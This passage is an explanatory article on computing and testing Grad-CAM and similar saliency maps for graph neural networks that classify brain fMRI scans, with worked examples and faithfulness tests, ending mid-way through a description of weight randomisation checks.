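# Whether Grad-CAM and similar saliency maps show what graph neural networks rely on when they classify brain scans

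## How does a graph neural network classify a brain scan?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, a set of nodes connected by edges. Researchers use GNNs to classify people from their brain scans, for example to distinguish patients with autism or depression from healthy controls, or men from women. In most of this work, the nodes represent brain regions and the edges represent connections between them. Many studies then add a saliency map, which gives each region or connection an importance score, and present the top-scoring regions as the ones the GNN relied on. Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's features by averaged gradients, is a widely used way to compute these scores.

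A saliency map raises two separate questions. The first is whether it shows what the network relies on, and the second is whether what the network relies on reflects a real difference between the two groups' brains. The answers depend partly on how researchers turn the scan into a graph and how they design the network to process it.

### From scan to graph

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects the changes in blood oxygenation and blood flow that follow neural activity. Studies in this field usually use resting-state scans, in which the person lies in the scanner without a task. The scan produces a time series for every voxel, a small cube of the imaged volume. Even at a coarse resolution of 5 mm, there are more than 10,000 voxels, far more than there are people in a typical dataset, and the signal in each is noisy. Researchers group voxels for this reason, according to *Discovering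 robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI* (Chan, Girish and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of 65 GNN studies. Most use an atlas, which divides the brain into fixed regions (often called regions of interest, or ROIs), and average the time series of all voxels within each region.

A saliency map can't show detail finer than the regions of the atlas. In the review, 58% of studies used the AAL atlas, usually in versions with 90 or 116 regions. It is based on one healthy young adult, which makes it a doubtful fit for studies of children. Chan and colleagues also consider many of its regions too large and mixed for findings about them to mean much.

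The next step compares regions in pairs. If y_i is the average time series of region i, and σ_i its standard deviation, the Pearson correlation between regions i and j is

R_ij = Cov(y_i, y_j) / (σ_i σ_j)

The correlation between activity in two brain regions ranges from −1 to 1, and researchers call it functional connectivity. A high value means that activity in the two regions rises and falls together. Despite the name, it does not establish that nerve fibres join them. Calculating the correlation for every pair of regions gives a square connectivity matrix with one row and one column per region.

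Every pair of regions has a correlation, so the full matrix describes a graph in which every region connects to every other. Researchers commonly use a threshold to remove weaker connections, and 47.4% of the reviewed studies took their edges from a thresholded matrix. In *Understanding Graph Isomorphism Network for rs-fMRI Functional Connectivity Analysis*, Kim and Ye (2020) started with resting-state scans of 1,094 people and discarded 152 in which the head had moved too much, which left 531 women and 411 men. They divided the cortex into 400 regions, then set the strongest 30% of connections to 1 and the rest to 0. They chose 30% because it gave the best accuracy among the six levels they tried, from 5% to 40%. Other teams keep the actual correlations above the threshold, and Chan and colleagues found this choice more often among the best-performing models.

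Some GNNs cannot handle negative edge weights, so researchers commonly delete negative correlations when building graphs for them. *BrainGB* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of GNN designs on four brain datasets, follows this practice. Two regions whose activity moves in opposite directions then have no edge between them, just like two unrelated regions.

Each node also needs features, a list of numbers that the network takes as input. The most common choice, used in 58.9% of the reviewed studies, is the region's connection profile, which is its row of the connectivity matrix. Cui and colleagues compared this with simpler features for classifying the sex of 7,901 children from their scans. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Connection profiles scored 91.3. Node degree, which sums up how strongly a node connects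 to the rest, scored 68.2, and a one-hot code, which is 1 in the region's own position and 0 elsewhere, scored 50.0. However, Kim and Ye classified sex with 84.6% accuracy using one-hot codes and a different network, so the ranking does not hold for every design.

The choice of node features affects the saliency maps as well as accuracy. With identity codes, every person's graph starts with the same node features, and only the edges differ between people. With connection profiles, the correlations enter the network twice, as edges and as features. The correlation between the amygdala and the insula, for example, appears in both regions' features, so a high score for either region may come from that one correlation.

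### What one layer does

The graph convolutional network (GCN) appears in almost half of the reviewed studies. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, designed it for tasks such as sorting documents by topic with the help of the citations between them. One layer computes

H′ = σ(D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) H W)

H is a table with one row per region and one column per feature, and H′ is the updated table. A holds the edge weights. Adding the identity matrix I gives every region an edge to itself, so it keeps part of its own features. D is a diagonal matrix whose entry d_i is the degree of region i, the sum of row i of A + I. The two factors D^(−1/2) divide the weight of the edge between regions i and j by √(d_i d_j), which stops heavily connected regions from dominating the update. Negative edges can make a degree negative, and its square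 root is then not a real number. W is a matrix of trainable weights that all regions share. The function σ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

For each region, the layer computes a weighted sum of the region's own features and its neighbours', then recombines the summed features using W. The graph alone determines the weights in the sum, and training changes only W. This exchange of features between neighbours is called message passing.

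After two layers, a region's row can hold information from regions it has no edge to, which matters for saliency maps. In a chain of three regions, 1–2–3, with edges of weight 1, a single feature, and W set to 1, the degrees are 2, 3 and 2, counting the self-connections. If region 1 starts with the value 1 and the others with 0, the values are 0.50, 0.41 and 0 after one layer, and 0.42, 0.34 and 0.17 after two. The third row is still labelled region 3, but its value came entirely from region 1.

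Information spreads much faster through brain graphs than along this chain. With 30% of connections kept among 400 regions, a region has about 120 neighbours on average. Kim and Ye's network had five layers, and after the last one, the row labelled "left temporal pole" can contain information from most of the cortex.

Two other networks turn up often in brain studies. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) replaces the GCN's scaled blend with a plain sum:

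h_v′ = MLP((1 + ε) h_v + Σ h_u)

Here h_v is the feature vector of node v, the sum runs over its neighbours u, ε is a number that sets the weight of the node's own features, and MLP is a small fully connected network. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proposed this rule in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* because averages lose information. A node with one neighbour of type A and one of type B has the same neighbourhood average as a node with two of each, but the sums differ. The gain on brain scans can be slight. Kim and Ye's GIN classified sex with 84.61% accuracy, compared with 83.98% for a GCN on the same data.

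A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. A small trainable function scores every neighbour from the features of the two nodes involved, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) suggested that these learned weights might also help people interpret the model. However, Cui and colleagues point out that the original design does not use edge weights. In a brain graph, the correlations therefore determine which regions are neighbours, but their strength is lost unless the node features include it.

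### From regions to a class score

After the last layer, the network still has one row of features per region, and the readout combines these rows into one vector for classifying the person. Mean readout averages the rows, and sum readout adds them. Both discard the information about which region held which value, except where the features themselves encode it. Flattening, also called concatenation, lays the rows end to end. With 400 regions and 64 features each, mean readout produces 64 numbers and flattening produces 25,600.

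Flattening suits brain datasets because the atlas lists the same regions in the same order for everyone, so the final classifier can learn separate weights for each region. It would be a poor choice for graphs whose nodes have no fixed order, such as molecules. Cui and colleagues found that flattening beat the mean and the sum on all four of their datasets. On the children's scans, the AUC was 91.3 with flattening, 88.5 with the mean and 87.9 with the sum.

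Top-k pooling removes regions during classification. The pooling layer in *Graph U-Nets* (Gao and Ji, 2019) scores each node by projecting its features onto a trainable vector p, so that y_i = x_i·p/‖p‖. It keeps the k nodes with the highest scores, deletes the rest together with their edges, and multiplies the remaining nodes' features by a squashed version of their scores. The multiplication lets training adjust p, because the choice to keep or delete a node has no usable gradient. A deleted region may still have influenced the outcome, because earlier layers have already passed its features to its neighbours. Some brain studies nevertheless treat the remaining regions as the important ones.

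One or more ordinary layers then convert the vector into a logit, or raw score, for each class. For two classes with logits z_1 and z_2, the model's probability for the first is e^(z_1) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2)). Training adjusts all the weights so that the correct class receives a high probability. Gradient-based saliency methods work backwards from a logit to measure how strongly it responds to small changes in the features.

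A GNN's added complexity does not guarantee better predictions than a simpler model gives. On the children's scans, the best GNN design in the benchmark's main comparisons reached an AUC of 91.9, while a support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier, reached 89.4. BrainNetCNN, which treats the connectivity matrix as an image and uses no message passing, reached 93.5. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that basic GNNs do not clearly outperform methods without graphs, although more carefully designed GNNs improve on those methods.

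### Brain graphs and population graphs

In the brain graphs described so far, each person is a graph and the network classifies whole graphs. A population graph instead represents each person as a single node, and the network classifies the nodes. Each node's features summarise that person's scan, often after a step that reduces the number of features. Edges connect people who are similar in age, sex or imaging data, so message passing combines each person's features with those of similar people.

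Brain graphs account for 82.1% of the studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed and population graphs for 7.7%; some studies combine the two. In *Graph neural networks in Alzheimer's disease diagnosis*, however, Ali, Piana and colleagues (2025) found that most of the 73 studies they reviewed favoured population graphs.

A node score rates a region in a brain graph and a person in a population graph, where a high score identifies someone whose data influenced a classification. To draw conclusions about the brain from a population graph, the researcher has to score the individual features inside the nodes. The researcher can trace those features back to regions only if the step that reduced their number allows it.

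### The main datasets

A handful of shared collections supply most of the scans.

- ABIDE, for autism, pools scans from 17 laboratories: 539 autistic people and 573 controls. A second release has a further 521 and 593 from 19 sites, according to *Detection of autism spectrum disorder using graph representation learning algorithms*.
- ADHD-200 covers 973 people from eight sites; *ADBrainNet*, a study that classifies both autism and ADHD, counts 362 with ADHD, 585 controls and 26 without a settled diagnosis.
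- REST-meta-MDD, for major depression, has 1,300 patients and 1,128 controls from 25 sites, by the count in *Multi-atlas ensemble graph neural network model for major depressive disorder detection*.
- ADNI, the main source for the studies that Ali and colleagues reviewed, includes people with Alzheimer's disease, people with mild cognitive impairment and healthy controls. The studies that used only its fMRI scans were small, with between 72 and 635 people.
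- The Human Connectome Project scanned healthy volunteers and supplied Kim and Ye's data. Researchers use it to classify sex or to predict age.

### Why researchers want a map

Researchers mainly hope to find biomarkers, measurable signs of a disorder in the body. Psychiatrists still diagnose from clusters of symptoms, and *The ADHD-200 Consortium* (2012) described clinically useful biomarkers as rare. The group behind REST-meta-MDD stated the same aim, "towards neuroimaging biomarkers", in the subtitle of *The DIRECT consortium and the REST-meta-MDD project* by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022). A classifier alone contributes little to this aim. Chan and colleagues put the mean reported accuracy at 75.7% and note that clinics rarely adopt such models, so for many studies the list of regions is more valuable than the classifier. Their review treats regions or connections with high scores as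 candidate biomarkers, which still need separate evidence.

The other reason is to check the model. A network can classify scans fairly accurately using information that has little to do with the disorder. *ADHD-200 Global Competition: diagnosing ADHD using personal characteristic data can outperform resting state fMRI measurements* describes one entry to a contest on the ADHD-200 data. If personal characteristics also affect the scans, a network may rely on those effects instead of anything specific to ADHD. It may also rely on head movement, and Kim and Ye removed the scans with the most movement to limit its effect on training. In collections with many sites, a network may rely on differences between scanners, particularly where some sites contributed a larger share of patients than others. A map could reveal that a network relies on such information, but only if the map is faithful, meaning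 that it reflects what the model's output depends on.

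## How is a Grad-CAM map computed on a brain graph?

Gradient maps, CAM and Grad-CAM each explain one logit, such as the network's raw score for depression, given one person's brain graph. The trained weights stay fixed. For gradient maps and Grad-CAM, software works backwards from the logit to compute its derivative with respect to every number in a chosen layer. Each derivative measures how fast the logit changes when one number changes slightly and the others in that layer stay the same. Training uses the same kind of calculation, so making a map for a trained network takes little computation. CAM uses the weights of the final classifier instead of derivatives.

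Computer-vision researchers devised all three methods for networks that classify images, where the map marks parts of a picture. *Graph Saliency Maps through Spectral Convolutional Networks* (Arslan, Ktena and colleagues, 2018) applied CAM to brain graphs to find which regions a network used to classify sex from 5,430 resting-state scans. *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) adapted all three methods to graphs. It used them on molecules, with atoms as nodes, to find the groups of atoms that give a molecule properties such as toxicity. Later brain studies used the same formulas with brain regions as nodes.

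### Gradient maps

The plain gradient map goes all the way back to the input. If X_n is the list of input features of region n, and y is the logit, Pope and colleagues define the region's score as

score(n) = ‖ReLU(∂y/∂X_n)‖

Each region has one derivative per feature. ReLU sets the negative derivatives to zero, and the norm ‖·‖ then takes the length of the resulting vector, which gives one number per region.

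A derivative measures how sensitive the logit is to a feature, which is different from how much the feature contributes to it. If a feature x enters the logit as 3x, its derivative is always 3, but the feature adds nothing to the logit when x is 0 and adds 30 when x is 10. Gradient maps also tend to be noisy, which is one reason researchers looked for alternatives.

Unlike a pixel in an image, each correlation in a connection profile enters the network in several places, and in a real scan all these copies change together. The gradient map is computed as if each copy could change alone, so it measures responses to small changes that no scan could produce. Summing the derivatives over all copies of a correlation would give the response to a real change, but the standard formula does not do this.

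### From CAM to Grad-CAM

CAM uses the output of the last message-passing layer, a table with one row of learned features for each brain region. Each column is a channel, which holds the values of one feature across all regions. Arslan and colleagues trained a network with 128 channels and 55 regions.

The method requires a mean readout followed directly by one linear layer. Write H_nk for the value of channel k at region n, w_k for the weight that connects channel k to the class, and N for the number of regions. Without a bias term, the logit is

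y = Σ_k w_k · (1/N) Σ_n H_nk = (1/N) Σ_n (Σ_k w_k H_nk)

The second form only changes the order of the sums, but it splits the logit into one part per region. The expression in brackets is the region's CAM score:

CAM(n) = Σ_k w_k H_nk

The logit is then the average of the CAM scores. Arslan and colleagues keep negative scores, while Pope and colleagues set them to zero with ReLU.

Many networks have several layers between the readout and the logit, so no single weight w_k connects a channel to a class. Grad-CAM puts an averaged gradient in its place:

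α_k = (1/N) Σ_n ∂y/∂H_nk

Grad-CAM(n) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k H_nk)

The software runs the brain graph through the network and stores the table H at the chosen layer. It then works backwards from the logit to get one derivative for each channel at each region. It averages each channel's derivatives over the regions to get that channel's weight. At each region, it multiplies the channels by their weights and adds up the results. Finally, it applies ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero.

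The formula needs only derivatives, so it can use any layer. Pope and colleagues report maps from the last layer and an average of the maps from all three layers of their network. Each further layer mixes information from more distant nodes into a node's row, so the average combines scores that refer to neighborhoods of different sizes.

### An example with three regions

Suppose a brain has three regions, and the last layer has two channels. The class weights are (3, −1), the readout is the mean, and there is no bias. Region A has features (2, 0), B has (1, 1), and C has (0, 3).

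The mean of the three rows is (1, 4/3), so the logit is 3 × 1 − 1 × 4/3 = 5/3. Each region contributes a third of the mean, so the derivative of the logit with respect to channel 1 is 3 × 1/3 = 1 at every region. For channel 2 it is −1 × 1/3 = −1/3. Because the derivatives are the same at every region, averaging them over regions leaves them unchanged, and the channel weights are α = (1, −1/3).

| Region | Features | CAM | Grad-CAM before ReLU | Grad-CAM after ReLU |
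|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| C | (0, 3) | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | | 5 | 5/3 | 8/3 |

Every CAM score is three times the Grad-CAM score because the formulas from Pope and colleagues differ by the factor N, which is 3 here. This factor does not change the ranking of the regions, and rescaling the map removes it. Pope and colleagues call the two maps equivalent for this kind of network. A plain gradient map at this layer would give all three regions the same score, because their derivatives are identical. Grad-CAM gives them different scores only because it multiplies the derivatives by the features.

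Before ReLU, the Grad-CAM scores sum to the logit, so each score is the region's exact contribution to it. Region C lowers the logit by 1, so it is evidence against the class. ReLU sets C's score to zero, and the remaining scores then sum to more than the logit. Someone who sees only the final map cannot tell C from a region with no effect.

The sum rule depends on several features of the example:

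- The map comes from the layer just before the readout. In earlier layers, the derivatives differ between regions because message passing gives the regions different weights.
- The readout is a mean or a sum. Flattening lets every region have its own derivatives, and averaging them loses the differences.
- The layers after the readout have no biases. A single linear layer with a bias b gives scores that sum to y − b.
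- The scores are the ones before ReLU.

Even when the rule holds, it divides up only one logit, while the predicted probability depends on the difference between the two logits. Suppose the other class in the example has weights (3, −2). Its Grad-CAM scores before ReLU are 2 for A, 1/3 for B and −2 for C, and its logit is 1/3. Region A adds 2 to both logits, so it has no effect on the probability. Region C lowers the first class's logit by 1 and the other's by 2, so its net effect supports the first class more than any other region's does. The Grad-CAM map for the first class still ranks A highest and gives C zero.

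Arslan and colleagues found that the same regions stood out for women and for men, with consistently higher values for women. They attribute this to the classifier needing to recognise only one of the two classes. Regions that raise both logits would also produce this pattern. Subtracting one class's map from the other's before applying ReLU would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Different calculations under one name

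In Alzheimer's research, Zhou, He and colleagues (2022) come closest to the standard formula in *Interpretable Graph Convolutional Network of Multi-Modality Brain Imaging for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*. They take the last of three GCN layers, average the gradients over 90 regions and apply ReLU. Their formulas show a single linear layer after the readout, but the network they trained has three fully connected layers there, so the scores need not sum to the logit. Unlike the graphs in most fMRI studies, theirs uses measurements from one structural MRI scan and two kinds of PET scan as each region's features, and joins each region to the ten with the most similar measurements. Message passing therefore mixes the features of regions that are already similar, which makes it harder to attribute a high score to one of them.

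Other researchers skip the averaging. *DS-GCNs* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2020) also classifies Alzheimer's disease, using a network that processes a series of connectivity matrices from successive parts of the scan. The paper's formula multiplies each region's features by that region's own gradient. This makes no difference in the three-region example, where every region has the same gradient, but it matters when the later layers treat regions differently, as they do after flattening. In that case, keeping each region's own gradient also preserves the sum rule, as long as the later layers use only linear steps and ReLU and have no biases.

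In *Hierarchical Graph Convolutional Network Built by Multiscale Atlases for Brain Disorder Diagnosis*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also multiply each gradient by the corresponding feature value. Their network has a single channel in each GCN layer, so averaging the gradients would leave one weight for the whole brain, and the map would rank regions only by their feature values. The network applies five atlases in sequence, from 500 regions down to 100, and the researchers compute a separate map for each.

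Xing and colleagues also start from the probability of Alzheimer's disease instead of its logit. For two classes, the derivative of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the derivative of the difference between the logits. This has the advantage that a region like A in the example, which raises both logits equally, gets no credit. The drawback is that p(1 − p) shrinks from 0.25 when the network is undecided to about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If researchers average the maps over people, a person the network classifies with near certainty can count about 1/25 as much as someone on the borderline.

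Qin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Universum Inspired Graph Contrast Learning for Major Depressive Disorder Identification*, chose the logit to avoid this loss of gradient. Their network keeps a table of features for every time point in the scan, so they average the gradients over both regions and time points:

α_k = (1/TN) Σ_t Σ_n ∂y/∂H_tnk

Qin and colleagues' equations average the features over the T time points, weight them and then apply ReLU. Their pseudo-code applies ReLU before averaging, which can give a different map. If a region's weighted total is 3 at the first of two time points and −3 at the second, its score is 0 under the equations and 1.5 under the pseudo-code. Qin and colleagues present the method as measuring importance in time as well as space, but both versions give only one number per region, which doesn't show when the region mattered.

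Their description also leaves unclear which class the map is computed for. The text allows either the person's true diagnosis or the network's prediction, but the pseudo-code uses the prediction. At one of their test sites, the network was right for 67% of people. For the other third, the two options would produce maps for opposite classes.

#### Pooling and regression

When a network merges nodes, its last layer has fewer nodes than the original graph, so researchers have to transfer the Grad-CAM map back to the original nodes. In *A multicohort geometric deep learning study*, Wu, Besson and colleagues (2022) built graphs from the shape of the brain's surface, with 47,616 points as nodes and their coordinates as features. Four pooling layers each halved the number of nodes, leaving 2,976. The researchers computed Grad-CAM scores for these nodes and interpolated them back to the full surface.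 Each score in the last layer stands for 16 of the original points on average, so the finer detail in the published map comes from interpolation.

Their network predicts a person's fluid intelligence score, not a class, so they use the gradient of the predicted score in place of the gradient of a class logit. The rest of the formula stays the same. ReLU then keeps the places that push the prediction up and removes those that pull it down, even for someone whose predicted score is low. To see the removed places, a researcher would have to repeat the calculation with the sign of the gradient reversed, whereas with two classes they could look at the map for the other class.

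#### Population graphs

*A multi-view graph neural network framework for Parkinson's disease identification* (Lu, Zhao and Wei, 2026) applies Grad-CAM to a population graph of 103 people. Each person's features are their connectivity matrix, written as one long list, plus their age and sex. The researchers build a separate graph for each short window of the scan and combine the results.

N in the Grad-CAM formula now stands for the number of people. The method therefore averages the gradients over patients and controls, and the weighted sum at each node gives one score per person in each window. Scoring connections requires continuing the calculation back to the input features, and scoring regions then requires a rule for combining each region's 115 connections. Lu and colleagues report scores for regions and lobes, and describe the map as showing important connections, but their formulas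 end at the score per person. The formulas don't show how the frontal lobe, for example, got the highest total.

### Grad-CAM at the input layer

Kim and Ye moved the calculation from the output end of the network to the input. They argued that a map of regions should be computed there, before message passing mixes the regions together.

Their node features are one-hot codes, so the input table X is an identity matrix with one row and one column for each of the 400 regions. Row i is the node for region i, and column j is the code for region j. Each column is a channel in the Grad-CAM formula. Kim and Ye sum the gradients over nodes instead of averaging them, which only multiplies all the scores by N, and they leave out ReLU:

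α_j = Σ_i ∂y/∂X_ij

S = Σ_j α_j x_j

Here x_j is column j of X. Because X is the identity matrix, this column has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying it by α_j puts that weight in position j of the map and adds nothing to the other positions. The score of region j is therefore

S_j = Σ_i ∂y/∂X_ij

The formula adds up 400 derivatives for each region j. Only one of them, ∂y/∂X_jj, is for region j's own node. The other 399 measure how the logit would change if another node carried a little of region j's code in addition to its own. No scan produces such an input, because X is the same identity matrix for all 942 people, in both training and testing.

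The edges, which hold all the differences between people, get no score. They can affect the map only indirectly, by changing the derivatives.

A much simpler network shows how weak that link can be. Take one GIN layer with ε = 0 and no ReLU, followed by a sum readout and a linear classifier. Let u_j be the weight that the trained network gives to region j's code, and d_i the number of neighbours of region i. Each node's features count once for the node itself and once for each neighbour, so

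y = Σ_i Σ_j (1 + d_i) X_ij u_j

With the identity matrix as input, the logit is Σ_j (1 + d_j) u_j. The derivative ∂y/∂X_ij is (1 + d_i) u_j, and summing over i gives

S_j = u_j · Σ_i (1 + d_i)

The sum on the right is the number of regions plus twice the number of edges. Kim and Ye kept each person's strongest 30% of connections, so in this simple network the sum, and therefore the map, would be the same for all 942 people.

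Suppose there are three regions with weights u = (2, −1, 1), and that one person has edges 1–2 and 2–3 while another has edges 1–2 and 1–3. Their logits are 3 and 6, and differ only because edge 1–3 replaces edge 2–3, yet their Grad-CAM maps are both (14, −7, 7). Using only the derivatives ∂y/∂X_jj would give different maps, (4, −3, 2) for the first person and (6, −2, 2) for the second, and each would sum to that person's logit.

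Kim and Ye's network has five layers with ReLU, which makes the derivatives depend on the edges, so their Grad-CAM maps can vary between people. How much the maps vary has to be measured. Kim and Ye found the top regions more stable than those from CAM, but maps that hardly respond to a person's edges would also look stable.

### From individual maps to a list of top regions

Each calculation described so far produces a map for one person, but papers usually report a list of regions for a whole group. Researchers derive the group list from the individual maps in different ways.

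| Study | Treatment of each person's map | Combination | Reported regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arslan and colleagues | Keep the 3 highest of 55 regions | Count how often each region appears | Most frequent |
| Kim and Ye | None | Average over people, then rescale to 0–1 | Top 20 of 400 |
| Xing and colleagues | None | Average over all test subjects | Top 5 of 116 |
| Qin and colleagues | Rescale to 2–5 | Average over people at each site | Top 14 of 90 |
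| Lu and colleagues | Leave out misclassified people | Average within patients and within controls | Top 10 of 116 for each group |

Zhou and colleagues show the 20 highest-scoring of 90 brain regions for individual people, and average the scores within each diagnosis to compare the groups.

These choices can change the result even when the individual maps stay the same. Suppose one person's scores for regions A, B and C are 9, 2 and 1, and two other people each have scores of 0, 2 and 1. A plain average gives 3, 2 and 1, so A ranks first because of a single person. Counting how often each region is a person's highest puts B first, with two votes to A's one. Rescaling every map to run from 0 to 1 before averaging also puts B first, with 0.71 compared with 0.33 for both A and C.

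Rescaling stretches every map to the same range, including the map of someone whose scores were all close to zero, and removes any link between the scores and the logit. In the list from Qin and colleagues, the 14 values run from exactly 5 for the right hippocampus to exactly 2 for the last region, part of the right inferior frontal gyrus. An average over many people would almost never land on both ends of the scale, so the researchers presumably rescaled the values again after averaging. If so, a value of 2 means only that the region came last on the list, and the gap between 5 and 2 can't be used to work out how much more the hippocampus contributed.

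The order of ReLU and averaging also matters when maps are averaged across people. A region that adds 1 to the logit in half of the people and subtracts 1 in the other half has an average contribution of zero. If ReLU is applied before averaging, the region scores 0.5, higher than a region that adds 0.4 in everyone. The group map can therefore rank regions whose effects vary widely between people above regions with a small but consistent effect.

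Lu and colleagues leave out misclassified people, so their average map describes only how the network reaches correct decisions. A region that often contributes to errors would be important for understanding the model, but the average excludes those errors. The exclusion affects controls more than patients, because the network correctly classified only 55% of controls, compared with 92% of patients. The dataset has 18 controls, so the control map averages about ten people.

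Taking the top 5% of 400 regions always gives 20 regions, even if their scores barely differ from the rest or the network has random weights. Kim and Ye acknowledge that they set their threshold heuristically. They suggest using a statistical test instead, as classical brain-imaging studies do to decide which voxels to report.

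## What would make a map faithful, and how can that be tested?

The top regions in a saliency map are evidence of what the network relies on only if the map is faithful to the network. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how well a map matches what experts expect.

A map can be faithful without being plausible, or the reverse. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. A map that highlights the background is implausible, because the tumour is elsewhere, but it correctly shows how the flawed classifier works. In a brain study, a network might instead identify autistic people from traces of head movement in the visual cortex, while the map highlights the superior temporal gyrus, a region that several autism studies have reported. The map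 would look right to an expert but would hide the kind of fault that researchers hope a map will reveal.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A network can rely on part of a graph in two ways. The part is necessary if changing it changes the output. It is sufficient if keeping it unchanged keeps the output the same, however the rest of the graph changes.

Suppose a network predicts depression when either the left or the right hippocampus has weak connections. In a person with weak connections in both, either one is sufficient for the prediction, so neither is necessary. Deleting one region at a time would not change the prediction, which would wrongly suggest that the network uses neither. If the network instead requires weak connections on both sides, each hippocampus is necessary but not sufficient.

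Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) define these ideas strictly in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*. The highlighted part of the graph is strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph affects the output, and strictly necessary if every change to the highlighted part affects the output. A strictly faithful map meets both conditions. Nobody can try every possible change, so in practice researchers test a few kinds of change and measure how much the output moves.

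### Fidelity+ and Fidelity−

The most common tests delete part of the graph and run the same trained network again. Let G_i be the brain graph of person i, R_i the part that the map highlights, and p the probability that the network gives to the person's class. Over N people,

Fidelity+ = (1/N) Σ_i [p(G_i) − p(G_i without R_i)]

Fidelity− = (1/N) Σ_i [p(G_i) − p(R_i alone)]

A high Fidelity+ suggests that the highlighted part is necessary, and a Fidelity− near zero suggests that it is sufficient. Another version replaces the probability with 1 for a correct classification and 0 for a wrong one. *GInX-Eval* (2023) uses the absolute difference in probability, so a rise of 0.3 for one person can't cancel a fall of 0.3 for another.

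The three-region network from the previous section shows how much the choice of output matters. Its two logits are 5/3 and 1/3, which gives the first class a probability of 0.79. The table shows how the outputs change when a researcher sets one region's last-layer features to zero, or keeps only those features.

| Region | Grad-CAM score | Fall in logit when deleted | Fidelity+ (probability) | Fidelity− (probability) |
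|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| B | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

The map is right if the researcher measures the logit, because deleting A has the largest effect and lowers the logit by exactly A's score. The ranking is exactly backwards for the probability, because A raises both logits equally and C lowers the other class's logit more. The version of Fidelity+ that counts correct classifications is zero for all three regions, since no single deletion takes the probability below 0.5. The same map can therefore pass or fail depending on which output the researcher measures.

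Fidelity scores also depend on how much of the graph a map highlights. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that a map highlighting the entire graph gets the best possible scores but explains nothing. Comparisons between maps are fair only when each highlights the same number of regions or connections. The formulas also use each person's own map, so a good score does not validate a group's list of top regions, which may fit few of its members.

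Authors also use the same name for different tests. Chan and colleagues define Fidelity+ much as above: they delete the node features with the highest scores and run the same model. *Evaluating XAI algorithms*, a web page about RE-CONFIRM, a set of tests for brain-scan maps, describes Fidelity+ as keeping the most important features, training another model on them and checking that the prediction changes little. A good map should produce a large change under the first definition and a small one under the second. The page's results tables mark higher values as better, which fits the first definition but conflicts with the page's own description. Anyone comparing Fidelity+ values from two papers has to check which features each one deleted and whether it trained a new model.

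### Deletion curves and a random baseline

With a deletion curve, the researcher doesn't have to choose a single number of regions to delete. The researcher deletes regions in steps, highest score first, and records the output after each step. Suppose deleting the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of regions lowers the probability by 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.30. If straight lines connect these drops, starting from zero at no deletion, the area under the curve is 0.10.

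That number means little until the researcher repeats the procedure with regions in random order. If random deletions lower the probability by 0.02, 0.05, 0.09, 0.14 and 0.20, the area is 0.04, and the map has found regions that affect the output more than most. If the two areas are about the same, the map ranks regions no better than chance by this test. The researcher can also delete the lowest-scoring regions first, which should keep the output steady for as long as possible if the map is faithful.

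In a brain graph, the random baseline can be too easy to beat. Deleting a region with many strong connections disturbs more of the graph than deleting a weakly connected one, whatever the network has learned, so a map that ranked regions by their number of connections could beat random order. A stricter baseline would delete random regions with about as many connections as the highlighted ones.

### Removing features and retraining

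Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced for images in 2019, deletes the highlighted features from every training and test example and then trains a new network from scratch. The researcher compares this network's accuracy with the accuracy of one trained after random deletions. Because the new network sees gaps throughout training, it has a chance to adapt to them.

A large loss of accuracy shows that the deleted features held information about the class that the remaining ones lack. A small loss is harder to interpret, because the original network may have relied on the left hippocampus even though a new one trained without it can do just as well with the right. ROAR therefore tests what information the data contain more directly than what the original network uses.

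The deletions can also reveal the diagnosis, a problem that Rong and colleagues identified in 2022 and that *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) also describes. If the researcher follows the maps and deletes the hippocampus in patients and the cuneus in controls, the new network can learn the diagnosis from which region is missing. Its accuracy will then stay high, and a faithful map may appear to fail.

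Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, adapted the test to graphs and applied it to Grad-CAM, among other methods. To score an edge with Grad-CAM, they averaged the scores of the two nodes it joins. They then trained new networks on only the highest-scoring edges, or only the lowest-scoring ones, and tested them on intact graphs. If a network trained on the highest-scoring edges matches the original accuracy, those edges are predictive. If one trained on the lowest-scoring edges does, the map has given low scores to predictive edges. If the new network fails to learn, Rezaei and colleagues draw no conclusion, because training can fail for many reasons.

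They also found that accuracy on molecules could stay high when nodes were left without edges, because the nodes still carried their features. This would be a serious problem for brain graphs that use connection profiles as node features, since those features would contain the whole connectivity matrix even with every edge deleted. A new network could classify people from those features and make any choice of edges look sufficient.

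### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the parameter randomisation test in 2018. It replaces the trained weights with random ones and computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. They found that some methods for images still produced very similar maps with random weights.

To measure the change, Chan and colleagues suggest the Hellinger distance. If a_n and b_n are the scores of region n in the two maps, each scaled so that its scores are non-negative and sum to 1, the distance is

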